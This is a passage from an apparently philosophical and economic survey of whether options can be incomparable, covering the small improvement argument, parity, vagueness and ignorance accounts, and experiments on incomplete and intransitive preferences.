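The inference needs a further premise. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a shopper prefers 3 apples and 4 oranges to 5 apples and 2 oranges. If she ranks all such bundles completely and transitively, she has a utility function, although apples and oranges are different kinds of thing. But she may be unable to rank 3 apples and 4 oranges against 1 apple and 7 oranges, which makes those two bundles incomparable. Both comparisons involve the same two goods, so the difference in kind between apples and oranges cannot explain why she can make only one of the comparisons. Incomparability ("incommensurability" in the paper) is a relation between options, not between the values they bear.

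Pluralism supports some rankings. Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto in *Dimensions of Value*. Under this principle, one thing is better overall than another if it is better along one dimension of value and at least as good along all the others. The principle doesn't cover trade-offs, in which each option is better along some dimension. Someone who accepts it can leave all trade-offs unranked or rank them all with a weighted sum, so pluralists can disagree about whether any options are incomparable.

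The same disagreement can arise about a single value. Derek Parfit thought that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in length and intensity, there is no precise truth about which is worse. Both ordeals are bad because they hurt, so the difficulty of comparing them does not come from having several values at stake.

### Refusing to put a price on friendship

Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incomparable because refusing to compare them partly constitutes certain relationships, such as friendship. If a stranger offers someone money to give up a friend, she will probably be indignant and won't ask how much. Raz thought that people are capable of having friends only if they regard friendship as incomparable with money, rather than as better or worse than it. Philosophers call this *constitutive incommensurability*.

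Chang objects that incomparability is the wrong explanation of the refusal. If friendship and money were incomparable, someone who sold a friend for a dollar would not have chosen the worse option, but people who value their friends think she would have. Chang suggests that they regard friendship as far more valuable than money, which she calls *emphatic comparability*. On this view, they rank friendship above any amount of money, and such a ranking can be complete.

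Raz could reply that selling a friend is wrong because it is a betrayal, whichever option is better. But then the betrayal explains the indignation, and we no longer need incomparability to do so. Also, even if friendship requires people to refuse the comparison, the comparison might still have an answer. A loving parent might similarly refuse to rank her children as musicians even though one of them plays better.

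### The small improvement argument

The most influential argument for incomparability does not depend on any special relationship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he attributed to Howard Raiffa. Raz applied the idea to value. In a version of Chang's, the improvement is an extra ten dollars of salary for the musician:

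1. The music career is not better than the law career, and the law career is not better than the music career.
2. The music career with ten dollars more is better than the original music career.
3. The music career with ten dollars more is not better than the law career.

The two original careers are therefore incomparable. By the first premise, if either were at least as good as the other, they would be equally good. The improved music career is better than the original one, so by transitivity it would also be better than the law career, contradicting the third premise.

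The second premise is hard to deny if salary counts at all. The other two rest on the same judgement, that the careers differ in too many ways for ten dollars to decide which is better. The argument is more persuasive than asserting that neither career is better and that they are not equal, because it gives a reason to think they are not equal.

The argument's conclusion is also limited. Carlson (2003) points out that a very successful career as a stuntman may be definitely better for someone than a very poor career as a philosopher, and a very successful career as a philosopher definitely better than a very poor one as a stuntman. Perhaps only careers with roughly the same degree of success are incomparable, which Carlson calls partial incomparability. In that case, a large enough improvement to one career makes the third premise false.

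In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) suspect that the argument proves too much. Suppose the head of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. A colleague objects that she must then think one more class as a teaching assistant would have made the first candidate's CV better than the second's. The objection sounds pedantic. One explanation is that people often use "equally good" coarsely. By a coarse standard, the first and third premises about the careers are true, but the second is false because ten dollars makes no difference. By a finer standard, the second premise is true, but we have no reason to expect the other two to be.

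A bigger improvement is harder to dismiss in this way, since a raise of several thousand dollars matters even by a fairly coarse standard. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines such variations and argues that an option combining a good feature with a bad one may be neither positive, negative, neutral nor even fairly neutral overall.

The derivation also assumes that "equally good" is transitive, but it is not if small differences do not count. *Comparative vagueness* (2026) develops a theory of comparative words based on *semiorders*, in which differences count only above a threshold, as they do for Fishburn's coffee drinker. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the music career has a value of 0, the law career 0.5 and the improved music career 1.2. All three premises are then true, even though each career has a numerical value.

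However, a semiorder limits how many improvements can leave the careers unranked. If neither original career is better, the law career's value is at most 1 above the music career's. Two successive improvements that each pass the threshold add more than 2 to the music career's value. This puts it more than 1 above the law career's, so the music career is now better. If someone thinks that two such improvements would still leave the careers unranked, a threshold cannot explain her judgement.

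### Incomparability

Raz accepted the conclusion as it stands. In his view, the two careers have no ranking, so the person in the example has not overlooked anything.

The main support for this view comes from trade-offs. Hans Kamp asked in 1975 whether Smith is cleverer than Jones if Smith is much better at solving mathematical problems but Jones is more quick-witted. Both abilities are signs of cleverness, and the meaning of the word doesn't determine how to weigh them. John Maynard Keynes had made a similar point about probability in 1921. One generalisation may rest on more experiments, another on more varied ones, and a third may be wider in scope. Keynes thought that none of them need be more probable than the others, and that they need not be equally probable either. Any ranking would depend on a particular set of weights, and it would not be correct unless there were some reason to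 favour those weights over others.

One objection to this view is that the same values can conflict in cases where the answer is easy. A brilliant career in music is better than a dismal one in law, and it is hard to see why this would be so if the values could not be weighed against each other. Raz's defenders can reply that every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer in the easy case, but not in the hard one. Chang instead concludes from the easy cases that the hard ones are comparable too.

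### Parity

Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She thinks neither was, and that it would be a mistake to call them equally creative because they worked in such different fields. But she thinks they are comparable, because they are on a par.

Chang argues for this with the *chaining argument*. Imagine a sculptor so much worse than Michelangelo that Mozart is clearly more creative than he is. Then imagine a series of sculptors leading from him to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last in a single respect. Chang's principle is that if two very different items are comparable, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, so he is comparable with the next one, and so on up to Michelangelo. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative, so they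 must be related in some fourth way.

Luke Elson objected in 2014 that this argument has the form of a sorites, the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but after enough removals only one grain remains. The repeated premise must therefore be false, even though it seems plausible at each step. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, we should expect Chang's principle to seem true at each step whether or not it is.

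The same series makes the problem worse, because Mozart is more creative than the first sculptor but, according to Chang, not more creative than Michelangelo. At some point in the series, a small improvement must therefore change the relation from "more creative" to "on a par". If small differences could never end Mozart's superiority, he would be more creative than Michelangelo. Chang needs to explain why small differences can end superiority but not comparability.

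Parfit and James Griffin had earlier suggested that some things are only roughly equal. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a prize. The novelist is no worse than one of the poets, and that poet is no worse than the novelist. The other poet has a small advantage over his fellow poet, but may still not be better than the novelist. Parfit later wrote that this imprecision would remain "if we knew the full facts", and he denied that it came from vagueness. Chang distinguishes parity from rough equality, which she takes to mean that one item is better but by no definite amount. Erik Carlson showed in 2010 how to define parity using only the three standard relations, so someone who accepts parity may not have to treat it as basic.

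### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz bases his account of parity on the idea that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of some attitude. On his account, X is better than Y if we are rationally required to prefer X to Y, and they are equally good if we are rationally required to be indifferent. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer X to Y and also permissible to prefer Y to X.

Suppose two rankings of the careers are rationally permissible. In one, the improved music career comes first, then the original music career, then law. In the other, law comes first, then the improved music career, then the original. Both rankings place the improved music career above the original, so it is better than the original. The rankings differ on whether each music career is above law, so each is on a par with law. All three premises of the small improvement argument are then true, and the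 two rankings explain why an extra ten dollars does not make the music career better than law.

The account allows for many more relations. A person can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. At least one of these four states must be permissible, and any combination of them might be, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Three are the standard relations, in which the only permissible state is a preference for X, a preference for Y, or indifference. In a fourth, only the absence of all three attitudes is permissible, so the items are incomparable even in Chang's narrow sense. In four others, both preferences are permissible, so these are forms of parity. The remaining seven have no familiar names.

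Dorr and colleagues object to one of those seven. Suppose reason permits us to prefer X to Y or to be indifferent between them, but permits no other attitude. Rabinowicz counts X as at least as good as Y if reason requires us either to prefer X or to be indifferent, so X is at least as good as Y, but Y is not at least as good as X. X is then better than Y by the usual definition, but not by Rabinowicz's, because reason does not require us to prefer X. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. Dorr and colleagues regard it as a reason to reject his analysis, because they find it obvious that one thing is better than another if it is at least as good as the other and the other is not at least as good as it.

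### Indeterminacy

"Better" might be vague in the same way as "bald". A man with a little hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs he has. On this view, the music career is better than the law career, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which.

To see how this answers the small improvement argument, suppose there are several acceptable ways to weigh purpose against money, and each gives every career an exact value.

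| Weighting | Music | Improved music | Law | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours purpose | 75 | 76 | 70 | First and third |
| Balanced | 70 | 71 | 70 | Third |
| Favours money | 65 | 66 | 70 | First |

The second premise is true on every weighting. The first and third are each true on some weightings and false on others, so neither is definitely true or definitely false. But no weighting makes both true, so it is definitely false that all three premises are true. People may accept the premises because they notice that "music is better" is not definitely true and mistakenly conclude that it is not true.

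Dorr and colleagues find support for this in how philosophers describe the cases. Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths", Amartya Sen that we may be unable to decide, and Kamp that the answer is "perhaps not clear". These are natural things to say about borderline cases. People also say that a man is neither bald nor not bald, and we do not treat such remarks as refuting the laws of logic.

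John Broome went further and argued in 1997 that vagueness rules out incomparability. Imagine a range of music careers from terrible to superb, and suppose that those in some middle band are incomparable with the law career. The top of the band should be vague, because no exact salary marks the point where music becomes better than law. Take a music career near that point. It is indeterminate whether it is better than the law career, but it is false that the law career is better than it. Broome's *collapsing principle* implies that the music career is then better:

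If it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.

Broome thinks that any advantage makes one thing better, just as the slightest tilt of a pair of scales shows which object is heavier. But if the music career is better, then it is not indeterminate whether it is better, so the band cannot have a vague edge. Broome concludes that there is no such band. If it is only indeterminate which career is better, it is not false of either that it is better, so the principle does not apply.

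The collapsing principle has counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues describe a sculptor soldering a new crown to a bronze statue, when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The old bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the old bronze. The collapsing principle for "heavier" therefore implies that the statue is heavier. But the statue is not heavier than the old bronze and the crown together, and it is indeterminate whether they are heavier than the statue, so the principle also implies that they are heavier. The statue would then have to contain part of the crown but not all of it, which is false.

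Garcia and Werkmaster (2024) discuss a case more directly about value. Suppose that two suitors are alike except that A has a full head of hair and B is borderline bald, and that baldness makes a suitor worse. It is false that B is the better suitor, but it seems indeterminate whether he is worse. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also calls the principle dubious. Broome replied in 2009 to an objection of Carlson's by questioning whether any property's relevance to value is indeterminate. That reply does not answer the statue case, which does not involve value.

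Indeterminacy can be defended without the collapsing principle. In *How It All Relates*, Andersson (2017) rejects Broome's argument but still thinks that one of the three standard relations always holds, though it can be indeterminate which. Elson and Andersson argue that this theory is simpler because everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, and if vagueness explains the hard cases, we have no reason to add incomparability or parity.

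Chang's main objection is that hard choices do not feel like borderline cases. We can settle a borderline case of baldness by choosing to apply the word or not, and two people who choose differently do not really disagree. But a person who has listed all the acceptable ways to compare law and music still wonders which is right, and people who give different answers do seem to disagree.

Dorr and colleagues reply with a sequence that alternates between careers in law and careers in music. The careers in each field get better along the sequence, but each career is hard to compare with the next. People who deny that either of two neighbouring careers is better would also deny that the later one is good while the earlier one is not. Together, these denials about "good" imply that if the last career is good, so is the first, which is absurd if the first is terrible. The denials must therefore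 come from vagueness. They feel no different from the denials about "better", so the feeling that Chang describes does not show that something other than vagueness is involved.

### Ignorance

A simpler explanation is that the careers have a definite ranking that we do not know. Someone looking at two large jars of coins, each jar a different shape, may be unable to tell which contains more. If one coin is added to the first jar, it contains more than before, but she may still be unable to tell. Her judgements follow the same pattern as in Raz's case, although the numbers of coins have an exact ranking. The pattern alone is therefore not evidence that the careers cannot be ranked.

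The usual objection is that people can still hesitate when there seems to be nothing left to learn. Chang imagines someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of tea would taste better than the first, but not better than the coffee. She has tasted everything and is the authority on what she likes, so it is odd to suppose that she doesn't know the answer. But people are not perfect authorities on what they like, as the inconsistent answers about the Paris weekend showed.

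It is also unclear what could make a hidden ranking correct. The number of coins in a jar does not depend on anyone's judgement, but no similar fact seems to fix the exact rate at which money compensates for less music. Some philosophers accept such hidden facts about every vague word. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, although nobody can know it. On that theory of vagueness, explaining a failure to rank two options by indeterminacy is the same as explaining it by ignorance.

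### Does the word "better" rule out incomparability?

Dorr and colleagues also argue directly that nothing is incomparable. Their principle, *Comparability*, covers every comparative expression, such as "healthier", "funnier" and "more just". If two things can both be assessed for some quality, one of them has at least as much of it as the other. This condition excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two. The comparative must also keep one meaning throughout, so the principle doesn't imply that a seminar and Fifth Avenue are comparable in length.

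Some of their evidence comes from inferences that people make without hesitation. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. This would not follow if the papers could be incomparable. We don't make such inferences with every relation. For example, nobody concludes that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor is not part of the computer.

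A defender of incomparability could say that anyone who uses "as good as" assumes the two things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with sentences that normally reveal a speaker's assumptions. "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. Now suppose that Taylor's paper may be better written than Kyle's but less accurate. "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" still sounds fine, and doesn't seem to assume that the papers can be ranked.

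Their other main argument uses a principle they call *Strong Monotonicity*. Under this principle, anything good is better than anything that is not good, and the same holds for "healthy", "very healthy" and so on. The principle seems even more obvious than the inference about Taylor's paper, and it is stated without reference to comparability, but it conflicts with the kind of incomparability in Raz's example.

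Suppose that for any two music careers ten dollars apart, some law career is incomparable with both. We can pick two music careers ten dollars apart where only the higher-paid one is good. If the law career that is incomparable with both is good, it is better than the lower-paid music career. If it is not good, the higher-paid music career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the assumption.

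To avoid this, someone could say that no career is incomparable both with a good career and with one that isn't good. The boundary of "good" would then be a bottleneck that no chain of incomparable careers crosses. But the trade-offs between law and music are the same on both sides of the boundary, so it is hard to see why incomparability should stop there. "Very good", "extremely good" and "among the best" would each need a bottleneck too. Because speakers can draw the line for "very good" in many places, there may be so many bottlenecks that no incomparability remains.

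The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Johan Gustafsson did so for "good" in 2020 because it conflicts with incomparability. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) responds to the arguments that start from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable options.

The principle fails under one natural definition of "good". Suppose a career is good if it is better than some benchmark career. A law career that is incomparable with the benchmark is not better than it, so it is not good. A music career slightly better than the benchmark is good, but it may still be incomparable with the law career. This definition still satisfies the weaker principle that any career at least as good as a good one is also good.

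Defenders of incomparability must explain why Strong Monotonicity seems obvious. They could say that when people call a career "not good", they usually mean that it falls below the benchmark, and a good career is better than any career below the benchmark. Dorr and colleagues consider a similar explanation and find it too narrow. It does not cover "very sick", because "not very sick" does not suggest "rather healthy", yet the principle seems just as valid there. And if Cassidy is happy and Riley is neither happy nor unhappy, Cassidy still seems happier. Both sides' answers have drawbacks, but I think the conflict with Strong Monotonicity is the more serious problem for incomparability, because it does not depend on how we interpret "not as good as".

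Even if Comparability is true of English, it does not cover every relation people might use to rank options. Dorr and colleagues set aside phrases such as "at least as edifying and entertaining as", which can leave two books unranked. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that the analysis by permissible preferences could usefully replace the ordinary word "better", whether or not it captures the word's meaning. Dorr and colleagues allow such replacements, but reply that using a different relation does not solve a puzzle about what is better. The parent who follows only her children's unanimous judgements has an incomplete ranking whatever "better" means. The linguistic argument shows at most that she should not call it a ranking of what is better.

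### Which explanations allow a utility function

A real-valued utility function would rank the two careers, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater. Whether such a function is possible therefore depends on which explanation of the small improvement argument is correct.

| Explanation | Relation between the careers | Can one utility function represent the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
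| Incomparability | None of the three standard relations | No |
| Parity | A fourth relation | No |
| Indeterminacy | One of the three, but it is indeterminate which | Yes, on each exact weighting, but it is indeterminate which function is right |
| Ignorance | One of the three, but we do not know which | Yes, but we do not know which function is right |
| Threshold | Neither exceeds the other by enough to be better | Only together with a threshold |

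The two "yes" answers require the ranking to be both complete and able to meet the separation condition. A complete ranking would fail that condition if purpose had lexical priority over money and both could vary continuously.

Indeterminacy also differs from ignorance in that more information cannot resolve it. If the person choosing between law and music merely doesn't know how they rank, a better estimate of the weights brings her closer to the right utility function. If the ranking is indeterminate, she can still adopt the balanced weighting in the table, which scores both careers at 70, but no discovery could show that 70 is a more accurate score for music than 75 or 65.

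## Experiments on whether people can rank their options

Raz could stipulate that the person in his example ranks neither career above the other, but experimenters have to infer this from what people do. Forcing someone to choose between two options cannot reveal a gap in their ranking. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that someone with a complete ranking could have picked whatever an indecisive person picks from a pair.

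Letting people avoid the choice only partly solves the problem. A person who answers "I don't know" or asks for a coin toss may be unable to rank the options, but she may also be indifferent, have made a mistake, or need more time to work out her ranking. To rule out indifference, experimenters often make one option slightly better, as in the small improvement argument. Someone who was exactly indifferent should then take the improved option.

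### Paying to postpone a choice

For *Are preferences complete?* (2006), Danan and Ziegelmeyer recruited people for two sessions a week apart. In the first, each subject could choose between a sure sum of money and a lottery with equal chances of two prizes, or postpone the choice until the second session. Choosing immediately earned a small bonus, so an indifferent subject had no reason to wait. Enough subjects gave up the bonus that Danan and Ziegelmeyer called their preferences "significantly incomplete". According to an earlier version, *Are preferences incomplete?*, two thirds of the subjects whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness.

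The bonus rules out indifference as the reason for waiting, but a subject who has a ranking and is unsure of it may still reasonably give up a little money for a week to think.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had subjects choose among headsets instead of lotteries. The five models had similar prices but different features, and subjects saw all 26 menus of two or more models. Some subjects had to choose from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end of the session. One subject in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu, and winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. Of the 154 subjects who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and those subjects deferred on nearly half of the menus on average.

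In the first experiment, subjects could try out the headsets before making their final choice, so they may have deferred to get more information. In the second, they learned nothing new but deferred about as often. This suggests that wanting more information was not the main reason for deferring, although subjects may still have wanted time to think.

However, people sometimes defer for reasons other than a difficult comparison. The first experiment also included menus with only one headset, where deferring could only cost money. Fifty-eight subjects deferred on at least one of these menus, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. The second experiment had no such menus, so some of the subjects who deferred may also have done so for reasons unrelated to comparing headsets.

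If forcing people to choose hides gaps in their rankings, it should also make their choices less consistent. Among subjects who had to choose, 57% made choices without any cycles, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Much of this difference may arise because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtract the share of random choosers who would be consistent on the same menus, the figures become 57% and 61%. A personality questionnaire that measured indecisiveness gives better evidence. Among subjects who had to choose, 70% of the least indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third.

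*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) separates indifference from incomparability by letting subjects pick several options from a menu. Someone who is indifferent between A and B can pick both, whereas someone who cannot rank them can defer the choice. If a subject who cannot rank them picks both anyway, a third option may distinguish her from an indifferent one. If A and B are equally good, any C that is better than A must also be better than B, but if they are incomparable, C can be better than A without being better than B.

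In the experiment, 273 subjects faced 50 menus made up from pairs of £10 gift cards. Utility maximisation best explained the choices of 33% of subjects, and an incomplete ranking best explained those of 22%. The remaining 45% or so did not fit either kind of model well. Gerasimou counted a fit as good if a subject's choices deviated by up to 10% from the model's predictions, so even the subjects who fit a model well made some mistakes.

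### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) offered subjects a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they did not know. The prizes were the same, and the known odds improved from one choice to the next. Subjects could also let a random device choose for them. A person who is indifferent at one point in the series should prefer the lottery at the next, so indifference can explain only one use of the device. About half of the subjects used it more than once. Cettolin and Riedl also conclude that mistakes and intransitive indifference do not explain this repeated use.

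Subjects may also have been hedging. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may rank a mixture of the two options above either one, and that ranking can still be complete. Cettolin and Riedl tested this explanation in a further experiment by asking whether subjects would pay a small amount to use the device. Among those who used it repeatedly, about half were never willing to pay and a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl count the subjects who were never willing as having incomplete preferences, because anyone who strictly prefers the mixture should be willing to pay something for it.

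Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, draw the opposite conclusion from people's willingness to pay to randomise. Their 192 subjects played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of €20 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Receivers could choose a probability of accepting each offer. Of the receivers, 86.5% randomised at two or more offers, and 66% of those who randomised were willing to pay for it. Ong and Qiu take this as evidence of indecisiveness, because an indifferent person would pay nothing.

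Both experiments give good reason to rule out indifference, but they differ on what a person without a complete ranking would pay. Randomising in the ultimatum game also has a simpler explanation. A receiver with a complete ranking might prefer a 50% chance of rejection because it punishes an unfair offer less severely than certain rejection.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a test that can distinguish incompleteness from hedging. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, students stated what known probability of winning the prize was as good as a bet on that shape, and they could answer with a range. The experimenters then drew a probability at random. If it fell inside the range, the student was equally likely to get the bet or a lottery with that probability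 of winning.

Suppose a student answers "45% to 55%" for both shapes. When the known chance is 55%, she accepts an even chance of the lottery or a bet on the left shape, although she could have had the lottery for certain. If her ranking is complete, the mixture is at least as good for her as the lottery. The same is true of the mixture with a bet on the right shape. Someone who likes hedging should also regard an even mixture of these two mixtures as at least as good as the lottery. It consists of each bet with probability ¼ and the lottery with probability ½. Exactly one of the bets wins, so her overall chance of winning is:

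¼ + ½ × 0.55 = 0.525

She would then have to rank a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as high as a 55% chance. Her answers therefore don't fit any complete and transitive ranking that favours both hedging and better odds.

About one sixth of all rounds contained a range and answers that no such ranking could explain. Subjects could also mix the two bets directly, and did so in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of the rounds with mixing to indifference, 38% to hedging and 30% to incompleteness.

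They also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles, each pair having almost equal areas. Subjects were about equally good at identifying the larger shape in both pairs. Half of the subjects answered exactly 50% for both bets on the squares, which suggests indifference, but only 18% did so for the rectangles. The share of answers that no complete ranking of this kind could explain was 19% for the squares and 28% for the rectangles. Comparing rectangles means weighing length against width, so this result supports the view that trade-offs make options harder to rank. However, one shape was in fact larger, and all the subjects presumably wanted the money. The gaps were therefore in their beliefs about size, and the experiment does not show any in their values.

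Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reaches a different conclusion about why people randomise. In an experiment registered in June 2025, about 75% of observations were consistent with noisy choices, and fewer than 15% with a liking for mixtures. Halevy and colleagues argue that mistakes do not explain their own results, because the violations were large and subjects took longer over them.

### Saying "I don't know"

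Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 online participants to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they did not know. An algorithm used the answers to estimate each participant's taste for risk and predict which of two other gambles the participant would want. It ignored every "I don't know", so participants had a reason to give that answer when any other answer might make the prediction less accurate. A tenth of the participants received a bonus, which averaged $12.10.

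39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They probably didn't mean that they were indifferent, because they could also answer "the same". When the two gambles were identical, 93% called them the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. Participants tended to say "I don't know" about gambles with very different payoffs and "the same" about more similar ones.

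Uncertainty about the odds does not explain the result either. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants that the chance was exactly one third or one half, 37% still said "I don't know" at least once. In another version, where some payoffs were hidden and others were expressed as complicated formulas, 76% did so. Those participants lacked information about the options, so the higher figure does not show that their tastes were incomplete.

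The same participants also compared the gambles without the option of saying "I don't know". In 14% of the cases where they ranked one gamble higher with that option available, they picked the other when they had to choose. If every such reversal indicates a missing ranking, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is weak evidence, because each person made many comparisons and could make a mistake on any of them. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each of 45 comparisons, 90% of people would reverse at least one answer (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90).

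Nielsen and Rigotti have a better argument for a connection, because comparisons with more reversals were also those on which other participants more often said "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) similarly treats reversals between different ways of asking a question as a sign that people have no clear preference. But *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds that, once a model allows for noise, 80–90% of the experiments in two datasets are consistent with stable preferences. When the model also includes each subject's own stated valuation, though, choices often look inconsistent with stable preferences.

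Nielsen and Rigotti compare their result with earlier experiments. In the 1980s, Michèle Cohen and colleagues let subjects say "I do not know", but then chose for them. Robin Cubitt and colleagues (2015) let subjects say they were unsure at any point in a list of choices, with no effect on their payment. A much larger share of people report gaps in their rankings when doing so does not affect their payment.

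| Experiment | Consequence of not ranking the options | People who did so at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The experimenter chooses | About 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | A possible charge of £1 or 50p | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | The algorithm ignores the comparison | 39% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | None | 87% |

The tasks also differed in other ways, so cost may not explain the whole range. Shares of people are a poor measure because they increase with the number of questions. The 3% of comparisons in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment better measures the size of the gaps, at least for simple gambles. Nobody has run an equally careful experiment on choices like Raz's, where far more is at stake and the options differ in many more ways.

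### Refusing every trade-off

A lexical ordering ranks every pair of options, so these experiments would not detect one. Most of the evidence for lexical orderings comes from surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. Clive Spash and Nick Hanley reported in *Preferences, information and biodiversity preservation* (1995) that roughly a quarter of their respondents refused to trade biodiversity for other goods. Spash and Hanley called these preferences lexicographic, the economists' term for lexical.

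However, a respondent who gives a wetland lexical priority over income should offer everything she can spare, not refuse to pay, if paying is the only way to save it. Someone who offers nothing may be protesting because she thinks the polluter should pay or doubts that the money would reach the wetland. Researchers usually ask for reasons and exclude protest answers, but "nature has rights that I should not have to buy" could express either a protest or a lexical value.

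Asking how much compensation people would accept for losing the wetland is a better test, because someone with a lexical preference should refuse any amount. But people might also refuse because taking the money would feel like a bribe. Similarly, people refuse to sell a friend, and they don't first work out what the friendship is worth.

Follow-up questions suggest that many refusals are not absolute. Hanley and Jennifer Milne found in 1996 that nearly all their respondents said wildlife had a right to protection, but far fewer said so when protection would mean losing jobs or part of their own income. For someone who gives wildlife protection strict lexical priority, the size of the loss should make no difference.

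Other surveys ask people to choose between policies that differ in several respects, and some respondents always pick the policy that is best in one respect. Kjartan Sælensminde pointed out in 2006 that this may be a shortcut through a tiring questionnaire, or a result of the range of options in the survey. Suppose someone would give up at most £200 a year to save a species, but no policy in the survey costs more than £100. She will choose the policy that saves the species every time, even though she would not save it if that cost her more than £200 a year.

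A survey with finitely many questions cannot distinguish lexical values from a large enough finite weight on the species, because both would produce the same answers. Spash and Hanley's figure is therefore better evidence of how many people refuse to trade than of how many have lexical values.

### Choosing in circles

The classic evidence of intransitive choice comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which used five gambles.

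| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize, and so to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the difference in odds between A and E was easy to see, so they might prefer E to A. This rule resembles a lexical ordering that compares the chances of winning first, except that it ignores small differences in them. From 18 students, Tversky selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, and gave them each pair 20 times. For most of the eight, the choices they made more often formed a cycle.

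Tversky repeated the pairs because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, a finding that Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) describe as common in research on risky choices. But a cycle in someone's majority choices does not show that she ever had a circular ranking. Her ranking may have been transitive on every occasion but changed between occasions. If she ranks the options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

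Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober therefore used a stricter test in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). On any one occasion, a transitive ranking without ties can include at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if a person's ranking varies but is always transitive:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Three probabilities of two thirds just meet this condition, while three of 70% violate it. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many results that seemed intransitive were consistent with transitive rankings that varied. We cannot estimate how common circular preferences are from Tversky's experiment, because he selected subjects who showed signs of them. A person whose ranking changes between occasions still needs a different utility function for each ranking, so the reanalysis does not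 show that a single function is enough.

In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity. When participants could answer "the same" or "I don't know", only 1.7% of their strict preferences did, or 3.3% counting violations that involve indifference. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the participant had elsewhere called equal or unranked, compared with 22% of the transitive choices. Ties and missing rankings therefore account for some of the intransitivity, but most of it involved pairs that participants had been willing to rank. Among the readers who compared nine holiday packages, the median respondent was inconsistent on about 7% of triples.

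*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports violations of completeness and transitivity in the same experimental data. Theories of choice under uncertainty usually drop only one of these conditions. For example, theories that represent an incomplete ranking by several utility functions still require the ranking to be transitive.

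## Representing an incomplete ranking by several utility functions

Three options are scored on two criteria, where higher scores are better: A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3) and A⁺ = (3.1, 1). If one option is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both criteria, then A⁺ is better than A, and B is incomparable with both. This is the pattern in the small improvement argument.

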